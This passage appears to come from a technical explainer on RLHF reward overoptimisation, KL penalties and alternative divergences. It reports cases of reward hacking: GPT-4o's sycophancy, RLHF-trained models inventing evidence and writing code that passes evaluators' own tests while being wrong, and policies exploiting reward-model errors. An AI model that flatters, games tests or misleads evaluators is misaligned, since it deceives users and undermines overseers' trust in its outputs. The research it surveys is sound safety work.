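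In the summarisation task, training against an ensemble roughly doubled the length of both the summaries and the longest passage copied from the post. Labellers had slightly preferred longer summaries and copying, and training amplified both far beyond anything in the comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the examples they learned from but underestimate it far from those examples, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

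A simple calculation shows how a slight preference for length can become a large change. Suppose the lengths of the reference policy's summaries follow a bell curve with a mean of 30 tokens and a standard deviation of 10, and the reward model adds 0.01 for each extra token. A summary ten tokens longer than another then gains 0.1, which corresponds to a labeller preferring it 52.5% of the time. Under the target policy, the lengths follow a bell curve of the same width whose centre has moved by

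(reward per token) × (variance of length) / β.

The variance is 100, so the shift is 10 tokens at β = 0.1 and 33 tokens at β = 0.03. The second shift more than doubles the average length and produces a divergence of about 5.6 nats. The penalty limits the growth, but it is the same whether the added tokens are padding or useful detail.

Real reward models can have a stronger bias than this. The one that Stiennon and colleagues tested gave more weight to length than their human evaluators did. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar result from Singhal and colleagues, whose reward model was trained on votes from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. The policy trained with that reward model wrote long answers of lower quality.

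The direction of the change depends on the reward. In a third task, Eisenstein and colleagues rewarded summaries of news articles for being factually consistent with their source. The policies wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. Both summarisation policies started from the same pretrained T5 model but were then fine-tuned separately. Ensembles helped little with factuality, because all the reward models gave high scores to the same simple strategy.

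### Rescaling and clipping the scores

Developers often transform the reward model's scores before training. Even a transformation that keeps the responses in the same order, and so leaves test accuracy unchanged, can change the target policy.

Normalisation subtracts the average score and divides by the standard deviation. Ziegler and colleagues normalised the scores using samples from the original model, to keep the scale the same each time they retrained the reward model. Only the division affects the target policy, and it has the same effect as multiplying β by the standard deviation.

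That effect can be large. In the business-plan example, the scores have a standard deviation of only about 0.25 under the reference policy, because nearly all responses are either honest or flattering and the scores for those two types differ by half a point. Normalisation therefore makes every gap between scores about four times larger. At β = 1, this raises the exploit's probability from 1.7% to more than 98%, even though β and the order of the scores stay the same.

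Normalising rewards within each group of answers, as GRPO does, can magnify trivial differences. If the answers to one question score between 0.50 and 0.52, the gaps between them get as much weight as gaps a hundred times larger on another question.

The scale also determines the effect of fixed penalties that developers add by hand. Ziegler and colleagues gave a score of −1 to every story continuation that lacked a full stop in the right place. On their normalised scale, this was one standard deviation below the original model's average. If the reward model's scores had varied ten times as much, the same −1 would have made little difference.

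Clipping replaces every score above a chosen limit with that limit. This reduces the effect of extreme overestimates, but it also removes any additional reward for improving a response that has already reached the limit.

A log-sigmoid transformation has a similar effect without a sharp cut-off. It replaces the score r(y) with

ln σ(r(y) − r₀),

where r₀ is the score of a baseline response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r(y) − r₀) is the probability that a labeller would prefer y to the baseline, so training now rewards the logarithm of that probability. Well below the baseline, the transformed score rises almost as fast as the original. Above the baseline it flattens out, and no response can gain more than ln 2, or about 0.69, over one that merely equals the baseline.

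The next table applies both transformations to the business-plan example, with the honest answer as the baseline.

| Transformation | Honest score | Flattering score | Exploit score | Exploit's probability at β = 0.25 | Exploit's probability at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 98.2% | over 99.9% |
| Clipped at 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.8% | 98.7% |
| Log-sigmoid | −0.69 | −0.47 | −0.05 | 0.9% | 94.2% |

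Both transformations nearly eliminate the exploit at β = 0.25, but neither does at β = 0.05. With the log-sigmoid, the factor by which training multiplies a response's probability can be at most 2^(1/β) times the factor for a response with the baseline reward. This limit is 16 at β = 0.25 and about a million at β = 0.05.

The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline in the example were 4 instead of 1, the exploit would keep 82% of the probability at β = 0.25, because all three scores would lie where the curve has not yet flattened. Neither transformation corrects the order of the responses, so the policy still favors flattery over honesty.

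### The reversed sign

Multiplying the scores by −1 reverses their order. Ziegler and colleagues did this by accident in one run, which taught a model to write sexually explicit text. They attribute this to a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so it is unclear what the run was maximising.

Reversing both signs in r − β · KL gives −r + β · KL, which rewards the policy for moving away from the reference policy. A fixed string of 24 tokens, each with a one-in-50,000 chance under the reference policy, would receive a bonus of about 260 times β. A policy trained this way should produce gibberish, but the paper's policy wrote fluently. According to the paper, flipping the reward alone would usually have produced incoherent text, and also flipping the KL term kept the policy close to natural language.

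These statements are consistent if the first flip reversed the sign of the whole expression, including the penalty, and the second flip restored the penalty's original sign. The run would then have maximised −r − β · KL. The paper does not print the faulty code, so this is a reconstruction from its description and the outcome.

On this reading, the penalty worked as intended. It kept the policy close to ordinary fiction, and explicit fiction was evidently close enough for the penalty to allow it. Without the penalty, the run would probably have ended in useless strings of words, as another of the team's runs did. The penalty limited how far the policy moved but did not affect whether the reward favored the right kind of text.

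The instructions to labellers may explain why the model wrote explicit text. A rule meant to exclude such text had given it the lowest scores, and the reversed sign turned these into the highest. The bug is an established cause, whereas the role of the instructions is an inference by the researchers that fits what the model wrote. They suggested giving every labeller a way to halt training, like the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line.

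### Adding rewards together

Many developers train on a weighted sum of several rewards, w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …, for qualities such as correctness, safety and user approval. Each response's probability under the target policy is then proportional to its reference probability multiplied by exp(w₁r₁/β), by exp(w₂r₂/β), and so on. Each reward's influence depends on its weight and on how widely its scores vary. If a developer retrains one reward model and its scores spread out to twice the range, the effect on the target is the same as doubling that reward's weight.

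A small change in how rewards are weighted can change which answer the policy gives more often. Suppose a quality reward gives an honest answer 2 and a flattering one 1, while an approval reward gives them 0 and 1. If the quality reward has a weight of 1 and the approval reward a weight of w, the honest answer totals 2 and the flattering one 1 + w. With equal reference probabilities and β at 0.1, the target policy gives the honest answer 73% of the time at w = 0.9 and 27% of the time at w = 1.1.

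A plain sum also lets a very high score on one quality compensate for a failure on another. For example, one response might score 5 above the baseline for helpfulness and 3 below it for safety, while another scores 0.5 above it on both. If the developer adds the raw scores, the first response has the higher total, 2 compared with 1. If the developer applies the log-sigmoid to each score before adding, the totals are −3.06 and −0.95, so the second response ranks higher.

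OpenAI changed its mix of rewards before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) on 27 April to reduce the problem, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

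The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. In an early assessment, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had said that the update relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

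OpenAI established that it had added the new reward and that the released model was more sycophantic than its predecessor. The causal link between the two is an inference, because OpenAI reports no version of the update trained without the user ratings and publishes neither the weights of the rewards nor the spread of their scores. The explanation is consistent with how weighted sums work, but memory or the new data may have contributed as much.

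Before release, OpenAI tested the model with a small number of users and looked at measures that included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new reward used the same kind of feedback, so a policy that had learned to win approval would do well on this test. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test specifically measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model based on the users' response.

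OpenAI's account does not mention a KL penalty, so the part it played, if any, is unknown. In general, the penalty is poorly suited to preventing flattery, because an assistant already flatters some of the time and the policy can flatter much more often without moving far from the reference policy. In the business-plan example, raising flattery from 30% to 76% produces a KL divergence of about 0.45 nats, whereas moving to 98% exploit produces 6.7 nats.

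### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced a stranger habit to a single reward. The company's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's responses and "gremlin" 52% more frequent. Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4.

ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, including a playful one called "Nerdy". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned them about 78 times as often as other responses did. This was partly because its system prompt asked for playful language. OpenAI also compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward for the Nerdy personality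 tended to score the outputs with those words higher.

Developers applied that reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training creature words also became more frequent without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from one setting to the other. It also described a feedback loop in which developers use a model's outputs as supervised fine-tuning examples, which makes the next model more likely to produce the words from the start. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with creature words.

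Measurements show directly that the reward favored creature words and that their use rose in parallel with and without the prompt. It is an inference from this pattern that the reward caused the rise and that the reused outputs carried it into later models. The best test would be to retrain the same model without the reward, but OpenAI reports no such run. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking after the company withdrew the personality in March 2026, but this also removed the prompt that had asked for playful language. The company removed the reward from later training and filtered out examples with creature words, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training and used the words even more than GPT-5.4. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress them.

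A KL penalty offers limited protection against this kind of drift. An occasional mention of a goblin barely changes the probability of a whole response, so the penalty for it is small. If the supervised examples already contain goblins and the model trained on them serves as the reference policy, the penalty helps preserve the goblins. OpenAI does not say in its account whether it used a KL penalty in training.

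### Wrong answers that persuade evaluators

A reward based on human approval may also favour errors that people can't see, unlike creature words, which are easy to spot once someone looks for them. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The question-answering model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice.

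The researchers used three rewards. Two were reward models for the question task, one trained on people's judgements of answers with arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' responses. The third was an automatic check that gave a program the full reward if it passed the two simplest of its unit tests, which is closer to RLVR than to RLHF proper. This check simulated human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

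People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question and ten minutes for each program. The acceptance rates in the table cover cases where both the original and the trained model were wrong.

| Reward used in training | Change in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
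|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of answers with arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simplest unit tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the proportion of correct answers barely changed, but the question-answering models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Incorrect programs became harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests more often. One program passed every test that its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they had not become careless.

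As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for correct answers only. Correctness improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the original rewards. The researchers concluded that flaws in those rewards had caused the models to exploit human weaknesses.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast serious doubt on these results. They examined the code and concluded that major bugs may account for a significant part of the findings. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. After correcting the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

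The acceptance rates are therefore poor estimates of what a sound RLHF run would produce. The control's gain in correctness doesn't prove that the implementation was sound, though Wen and colleagues took it as a sign that it was. Training can raise correctness under a simple, accurate reward and still go wrong under a flawed one. They also report no KL coefficient, so readers can't tell how strongly the penalty held these policies to their starting point, or whether a stronger penalty would have kept the wrong answers easier to catch.

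## How far an imperfect reward can be optimised before quality falls

A KL penalty limits the harm that a faulty reward can do, but the limit is strict only when the policy stays very close to the reference policy. Suppose the true reward of every response lies between 0 and 1. By Pinsker's inequality, a policy K nats from the reference policy can have an average true reward at most √(K/2) lower. This bound is 0.1 at 0.02 nats and 1, the whole range, at 2 nats. Sharper inequalities still allow a loss of more than 0.99 at 6 nats. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 and 10 nats in their style tasks, and some runs from 2026 exceeded 25. At those distances, the effect on quality depends on which responses the reward model scores wrongly, and by how much.

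### Curves that rise and then fall

Researchers had often seen overoptimisation but seldom measured it carefully, because collecting fresh human judgements at many points along a run is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judge with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

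The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas fitted the change in gold score:

- for best-of-n sampling, R = d · (a − b · d)
- for reinforcement learning, R = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method, the size of the reward model and the amount of data. Roughly, a measures how fast quality improves at first, and b measures how fast the proxy's errors cancel the improvement. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the initial policy's quality at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. The researchers acknowledge that this curve can't be right for very small changes, because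 its slope is infinite at d = 0.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Larger proxies had smaller values of b, so quality peaked higher and at a greater divergence. Training the reward models on more comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, models of every size were barely better than chance. Quality peaked at almost the same divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

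Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to raise or lower quality by the same amount. A divergence that is safe for one method may therefore be wasteful or harmful for another.

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, at several strengths, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty stopped the policy earlier, much as ending the run would have. It also raised the proxy score at any given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. This fits the objective, because the penalty discourages changes that add divergence without adding proxy reward, and the objective contains no other reward.

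Gao and colleagues tested the penalty with one policy size and one reward model size, and they warn that the result could be sensitive to training settings. PPO's limit on each update also partly restrained the runs without a penalty. Because a reward model supplied the labels, the experiment doesn't cover cases where people prefer a worse answer.

The same pattern appears in recent runs. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model with nine methods, none with a KL penalty in its training loss. The score from a separate evaluator peaked at a KL divergence of between 27 and 45 nats, depending on the method. At the peak for PPO, that score had risen by 1.20 and the proxy score by 2.35.

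### How comparison data limits the useful distance

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves change with the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the average true reward of a trained policy can exceed the reference policy's by at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward across responses, K is the KL budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the probability that a given response is a suitable candidate for a given prompt. p is a simple way to describe how far comparisons on some prompts help with others. Under the model's assumptions, true rewards follow a normal distribution, and the reference policy's choice among candidates does not depend on their reward.

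One limit in the proof comes from the divergence and another from the data. For any positive number t, a policy within K nats of the reference can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This explains why quality in earlier experiments rose roughly with the square root of the divergence.

The other limit comes from the number of comparisons. Each comparison involves two responses, so M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are candidates for a given prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those yields only average quality. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM candidates. The expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution grows only as σ√(2 ln N), which gives the logarithm in the formula.

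Suppose p is 0.01 and σ is 1. With 300,000 comparisons, the data limit and the KL limit meet at 8.7 nats, and the largest possible gain is 4.2. With 3 million comparisons, they meet at 11 nats, and the largest possible gain is 4.7. Ten times as much data adds 2.3 nats to the useful budget and raises the largest possible gain by 12%.

Aouad and colleagues therefore advise that K grow in proportion to ln(pM). A smaller K misses some of the possible improvement, and a larger K risks overoptimisation. They also show that a policy can come close to the limit. If labellers compare every pair in a set of about √(2M) responses, their comparisons rank the set. Choosing the top candidate then gives a gain within a factor of about √2 of the limit once K and the amount of data are large. Noisy labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model lead to the same growth rate.

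The formula limits the best possible gain but does not predict a decline, since the limit stays constant beyond ln(1 + 2pM) nats. In the proof that the limit is nearly achievable, the proxy equals the average true reward given the data, so optimising it further never lowers expected quality. The falling half of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured requires a proxy that scores responses too highly when there is little data about them.

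Aouad and colleagues tested the growth rate with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A fixed 4-billion-parameter model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. They then took 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, selected the best of N responses by proxy score, and recorded the highest gold score across all values of N.

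The peak gain closely followed a constant plus a multiple of √(ln M). This curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation with noiseless labels, and 95% to 96% when noise changed about a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-N selection, a curve proportional to √M accounted for 80% of the variation and a straight line in M for 57%.

The exact form is less certain. For the smallest proxy, ln M fitted about as well as √(ln M). The two are hard to distinguish because ln M rises only from 6.4 to 12.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and √(ln M) is almost linear in ln M over that range. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(ln M) predicted significantly better.

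The experiment supports the claim that more data brings slowly diminishing gains, but gives less support to the advice about KL budgets, because the fits describe the height of the peak and not the divergence at which it occurs. The researchers also selected or reweighted sampled responses instead of training a policy, and reinforcement learning uses KL divergence quite differently. Developers don't know p for their own data either. They can use the rule to estimate how much to extend a budget that already works, but not to set the first one.

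### When a huge proxy reward costs almost no divergence

Aouad and colleagues assume that true rewards follow a normal distribution, under which extreme values are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines the case where extreme errors in the reward are more common. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

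The proxy reward is the true reward plus an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct) with c above zero. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target average proxy reward, however high, and any KL limit above zero, however small, some policy reaches the target while keeping its KL divergence from the reference policy below the limit.

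Suppose that, under the reference policy, the probability that the error exceeds t is t⁻² for every t above 1. Then one response in a million has an error above 1,000, and the average error among those responses is 2,000. If a new policy raises the probability of exceeding 1,000 to one in a thousand, and scales down the probability of everything else to match, these extreme responses contribute 2,000/1,000 = 2 to the average error, up from 0.002.

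The KL divergence hardly rises. The extreme responses have become 1,000 times more likely, a log ratio of 6.9, but they make up only a thousandth of the output, so they add 0.0069 nats. The other responses have become slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.001, leaving about 0.006 nats. At t = 1,000,000, raising the probability from one in a trillion to one in a million also adds about 2 to the average, but it adds only 0.000013 nats to the divergence. This increase is smaller because the log ratio only doubles while the share of output it applies to is a thousand times smaller.

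The next table applies the same change, raising the probability of exceeding t to 1/t, to errors with lighter tails.

| Probability that the error exceeds t | Added to average proxy reward | KL at t = 1,000 (nats) | KL at t = 1,000,000 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| t⁻² | about 2 | 0.006 | 0.000013 |
| e^(−t) | about 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Normal distribution, standard deviation 1 | about 1 | 500 | 500,000 |

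Exploiting more extreme errors takes no less divergence per unit of proxy reward gained with the exponential tail, and far more with the normal distribution. Only in the first row can a policy raise its proxy reward without limit at almost no divergence. In that row, for example, giving errors above a million a probability of 1 in 2,000 would add about 1,000 to the average proxy reward with less than 0.01 nats of divergence.

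Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" for a policy whose true reward is no better than the reference policy's despite an enormous proxy reward. The name can be misleading, because such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy. In the first case above, 999 responses in 1,000 come from nearly the same distribution as before. Training has failed to improve the model, and whether it has also done damage depends on what the rare exploits contain. Michael Cohen and colleagues describe another way a policy can depart from the reference policy with little penalty, which depends on the reference policy's uncertainty instead of extreme rewards.

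### Light-tailed errors, and why independence matters

If the error is light-tailed and independent of true reward, optimisation keeps improving quality. The target policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(proxy reward/β). When the proxy is true reward plus error, this factor is the product of exp(true reward/β) and exp(error/β). If true reward and error are independent under the reference policy, the error factor doesn't affect how true reward is distributed under the target policy, so the distribution is the same as with a perfect reward model and the same β. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true reward has no upper limit, its average under the target policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

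Error in the reward model still makes optimisation less efficient. If true reward and error both follow normal distributions with equal variance, only half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward. At a given divergence from the reference policy, true reward rises about 71% as much as it would with a perfect reward model, but it never declines as optimisation continues.

This is one reason Gao and colleagues concluded that independent noise could not explain their results. Under such noise, the gold score should have risen whenever the proxy score did. They expected the decline to come mainly from responses unlike those in the comparison data. For instance, a preference for longer answers may be right for the lengths in the data but wrong for answers longer than those.

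Without independence, light tails still limit how large the average error can become. Wang and colleagues give an inequality for this. For any positive λ,

average absolute error under the policy ≤ (1/λ) · [K + ln E_ref exp(λ · |error|)],

where E_ref is the average over the reference policy's responses. Suppose absolute errors under the reference policy follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.2. At 8 nats, the best choice of λ gives a limit of about 2.3, more than eleven times the average error at the start. With the t⁻² tail, the exponential average is infinite for every λ, so the inequality gives no limit at all.

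But stronger selection can stop improving quality even when the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward. Kwa and colleagues construct an example in which true reward follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Scores are exact for responses with true rewards below −1 or above 1, but responses in between receive normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. Most very high scores therefore belong to mediocre responses with large positive errors.

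Average true reward approaches 1 as the required score rises, not 0 as the paper states, because the responses near the top of the noisy band need the smallest boost from noise to reach that score. The paper's main point still holds, since true reward stops improving at the edge of the band however strong the selection.

In the business-plan example, every reward is bounded, yet honest answers become rarer as β falls. So although heavy tails can cause a KL penalty to fail, optimisation can lower quality without them.

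### Tests of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model. The scores looked approximately normal in two of the three tests. The results for Starling on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens poorly represent what a language model writes.

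Sampling rarely finds the most extreme responses, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored as highly as possible. The best sequence they found was so improbable under the Llama model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge from that model by 13.35 nats. The policy's average reward would rise by less than 0.03, far less than the gain from filtering ordinary responses by score at the same divergence.

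These tests give some reassurance about those two models, but they measure the scores, not the errors, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The researchers consider it unlikely that the errors would be heavy-tailed when the scores are light-tailed. Strictly speaking, no reward model with a finite context window can be heavy-tailed, because a finite set of inputs has a highest score. The practical question is whether the scores behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that training can reach.

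The proof shows that bad policies with low divergence exist, but training may never reach one. In the t⁻² case, 100,000 responses sampled from the reference policy have only about a 10% chance of including one with an error above 1,000. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and divergence would more likely rise together, in which case true reward might rise too.

The researchers worry more about runs where a controller adjusts β to hold the divergence at a fixed target, as in some experiments by Ziegler and colleagues. In these runs, the policy can raise its proxy reward further only by using its fixed amount of divergence differently. Once the exploits are extreme enough, the policy can raise the proxy reward by giving up some ordinary quality to make them slightly more extreme. This argument comes from a simplified model, and the researchers did not train a policy to test it.

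The reward models they examined appeared light-tailed, so they attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues measured to dependence between error and true reward. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones did not. Either way, they argue, the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does with imperfect rewards.

### Bounding the reward

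The simplest protection against heavy tails is to limit the scores, for example by clipping them. If every score lies within a range of width B, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy with a KL divergence of K nats from the reference can raise the average proxy reward by at most B√(K/2). At 0.006 nats, this is about 5% of the range, so a policy can no longer use exploits to gain huge rewards while staying this close to the reference.

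Developers have to limit each response's score, not just the average. If they apply a bounded function to the average reward, a policy can bring that function close to its maximum through rare exploits with enormous scores. The best remaining way to improve the objective is to reduce the policy's divergence from the reference policy, and Kwa and colleagues show that near-optimal policies then have almost the same true reward as the reference.

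Limits on the reward can also introduce errors. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

### Replacing the KL penalty

Another response is to keep the rewards and change the measure of distance. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making a response 1,000 times more likely counts as 6.9. The chi-squared divergence,

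χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1,

averages the ratio itself, so the same change counts as 1,000. In the t⁻² case, adding 2 to the average proxy reward gives a chi-squared divergence of about 1 whether the errors exceed a thousand or a million. More extreme exploits no longer come at a discount.

The change of penalty also changes the target policy. With a penalty of c times the chi-squared divergence, the target is

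π*(y) = π_ref(y) · (r(y) − t)/(2c),

where the threshold t makes the probabilities add up to 1, and any response with a reward below t gets zero probability. A response's probability now grows in proportion to its reward above the threshold, instead of exponentially.

In the business-plan example, we can compare the KL and chi-squared penalties fairly by choosing coefficients that give the same average proxy reward, here 1.25. A KL penalty with β = 1 gives 1.7% exploits and 41% flattery, while a chi-squared penalty with c = 0.30 gives 0.6% exploits and 47% flattery. The chi-squared penalty reduces the rare exploits by almost two thirds but makes flattery, the more common fault, more frequent. Weakening it to c = 0.05 raises flattery to 97% and exploits to 3%, and honest answers disappear because their reward is below the threshold.

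Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan use the chi-squared divergence in *Correlated Proxies* (2025). They consider a proxy useful if its scores correlate with true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and they define reward hacking as optimisation that breaks this correlation and leaves true reward below the reference policy's. In an earlier version of the work, they argued that a KL penalty on individual actions can be ineffective and proposed penalising differences in the situations that the trained and reference policies reach. Kwa and colleagues reply to that version that KL divergence has the same weakness when applied to those situations, so the choice of divergence matters.

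For single responses, a short calculation shows why the chi-squared divergence helps. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy, and let ρ be the correlation between them, assumed positive. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder, which has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, no policy can raise the average of the remainder above √χ². It follows that

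gain in true reward ≥ [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]/ρ.

With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. A proxy gain of 0.6 or less does not guarantee any improvement in the true reward.

Unlike the result on independent errors, this one needs only a correlation, which developers could estimate by having people judge a sample of the reference policy's responses. But both rewards must have finite variance. The t⁻² case has infinite variance, so a policy can raise its proxy reward without limit at a fixed chi-squared divergence, although very slowly. With a divergence of 1, using errors up to a million adds about 4.9 to the average proxy reward, and using errors up to a trillion adds about 7.2. The guarantee also fails in the business-plan example, where the correlation is negative because the proxy scores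 the flattering response above the honest one, and those two responses make up nearly everything the reference policy writes.

Rényi divergences generalise this approach. They have an order α, and a higher order penalises large probability ratios more heavily. KL divergence is the limit as α approaches 1, and the divergence of order 2 is ln(1 + χ²). In the t⁻² case, fixing a divergence of any order above 2 does cap the proxy reward.

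*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper bound on the gain in proxy reward when the reward's tails shrink at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to scale. When θ is below 1, such a reward can be heavy-tailed, and a KL penalty can fail. The gain is then at most proportional to (D + c)^(1/θ), where D is the Rényi divergence and c is a constant. The theorem doesn't cover heavier tails, such as power laws like t⁻², and gives no guarantee about true reward.

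An experiment tested this idea by deliberately making a reward heavy-tailed. The policy was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the proxy was a reward model with 0.5 billion. Raising the absolute value of each proxy score to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign preserved the order of the responses but greatly exaggerated the extremes. A stronger reward model, not used in training, provided the gold score. With the KL penalty, the gold score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and then levelled off.

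In another experiment, a policy attacked a reward model by searching for token sequences, including nonsense, with abnormally high scores. With a KL penalty, the policy's score from the attacked model kept rising, while its score from an outside reward model rose and then fell. With orders 2 and 4, both scores rose and levelled off.

Zhang and colleagues used a coefficient of 1 for every order. The Rényi divergence between two policies never falls as the order rises, so the same coefficient gives a stronger penalty at higher orders. Some of the stability may come from this extra strength, and a comparison with KL penalties of several strengths would help to separate its effect from that of the order. The experiments also provide little evidence about ordinary reward models, which Zhang and colleagues agree often appear light-tailed on familiar prompts.

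### The proxy stays wrong

Wang and colleagues object that keeping the policy near a reference can suppress valuable improvements as well as harmful changes, and that the policy still optimises the same faulty proxy. The chi-squared example supports them, since the new penalty made the exploit rarer but contained no information about whether honesty was better than flattery.

Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons between rounds of optimisation addresses the problem more directly. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curve to estimate the benefit. If k rounds cover a total distance d in equal steps, and each round has the same constants a and b, the final gold score is higher by b · d · ln k than after a single round over the same distance. Retraining reduces the losses that grow with distance but not the inefficiency present from the start. They did not test this prediction, which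 relies on simplifying assumptions.

Wang and colleagues offer a method that needs no new comparisons. They consider every reward function within an allowed distance of the proxy. A policy's regret under each one is the gap between the reward it gets and the most any policy could get. They then search for the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In practice, the method adds a bonus to some sampled responses, chiefly those with high proxy scores but low probability under the current policy. The allowed distance grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, because the proxy is less reliable there.

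In their comparison, the method reached a peak gold score of 1.43, against 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. A more pessimistic version, which protects against the lowest possible reward instead of the largest regret, reached 0.79. Two kinds of reward ensemble reached 0.94 and 1.00, worse than PPO with a single reward model, although ensembles had helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

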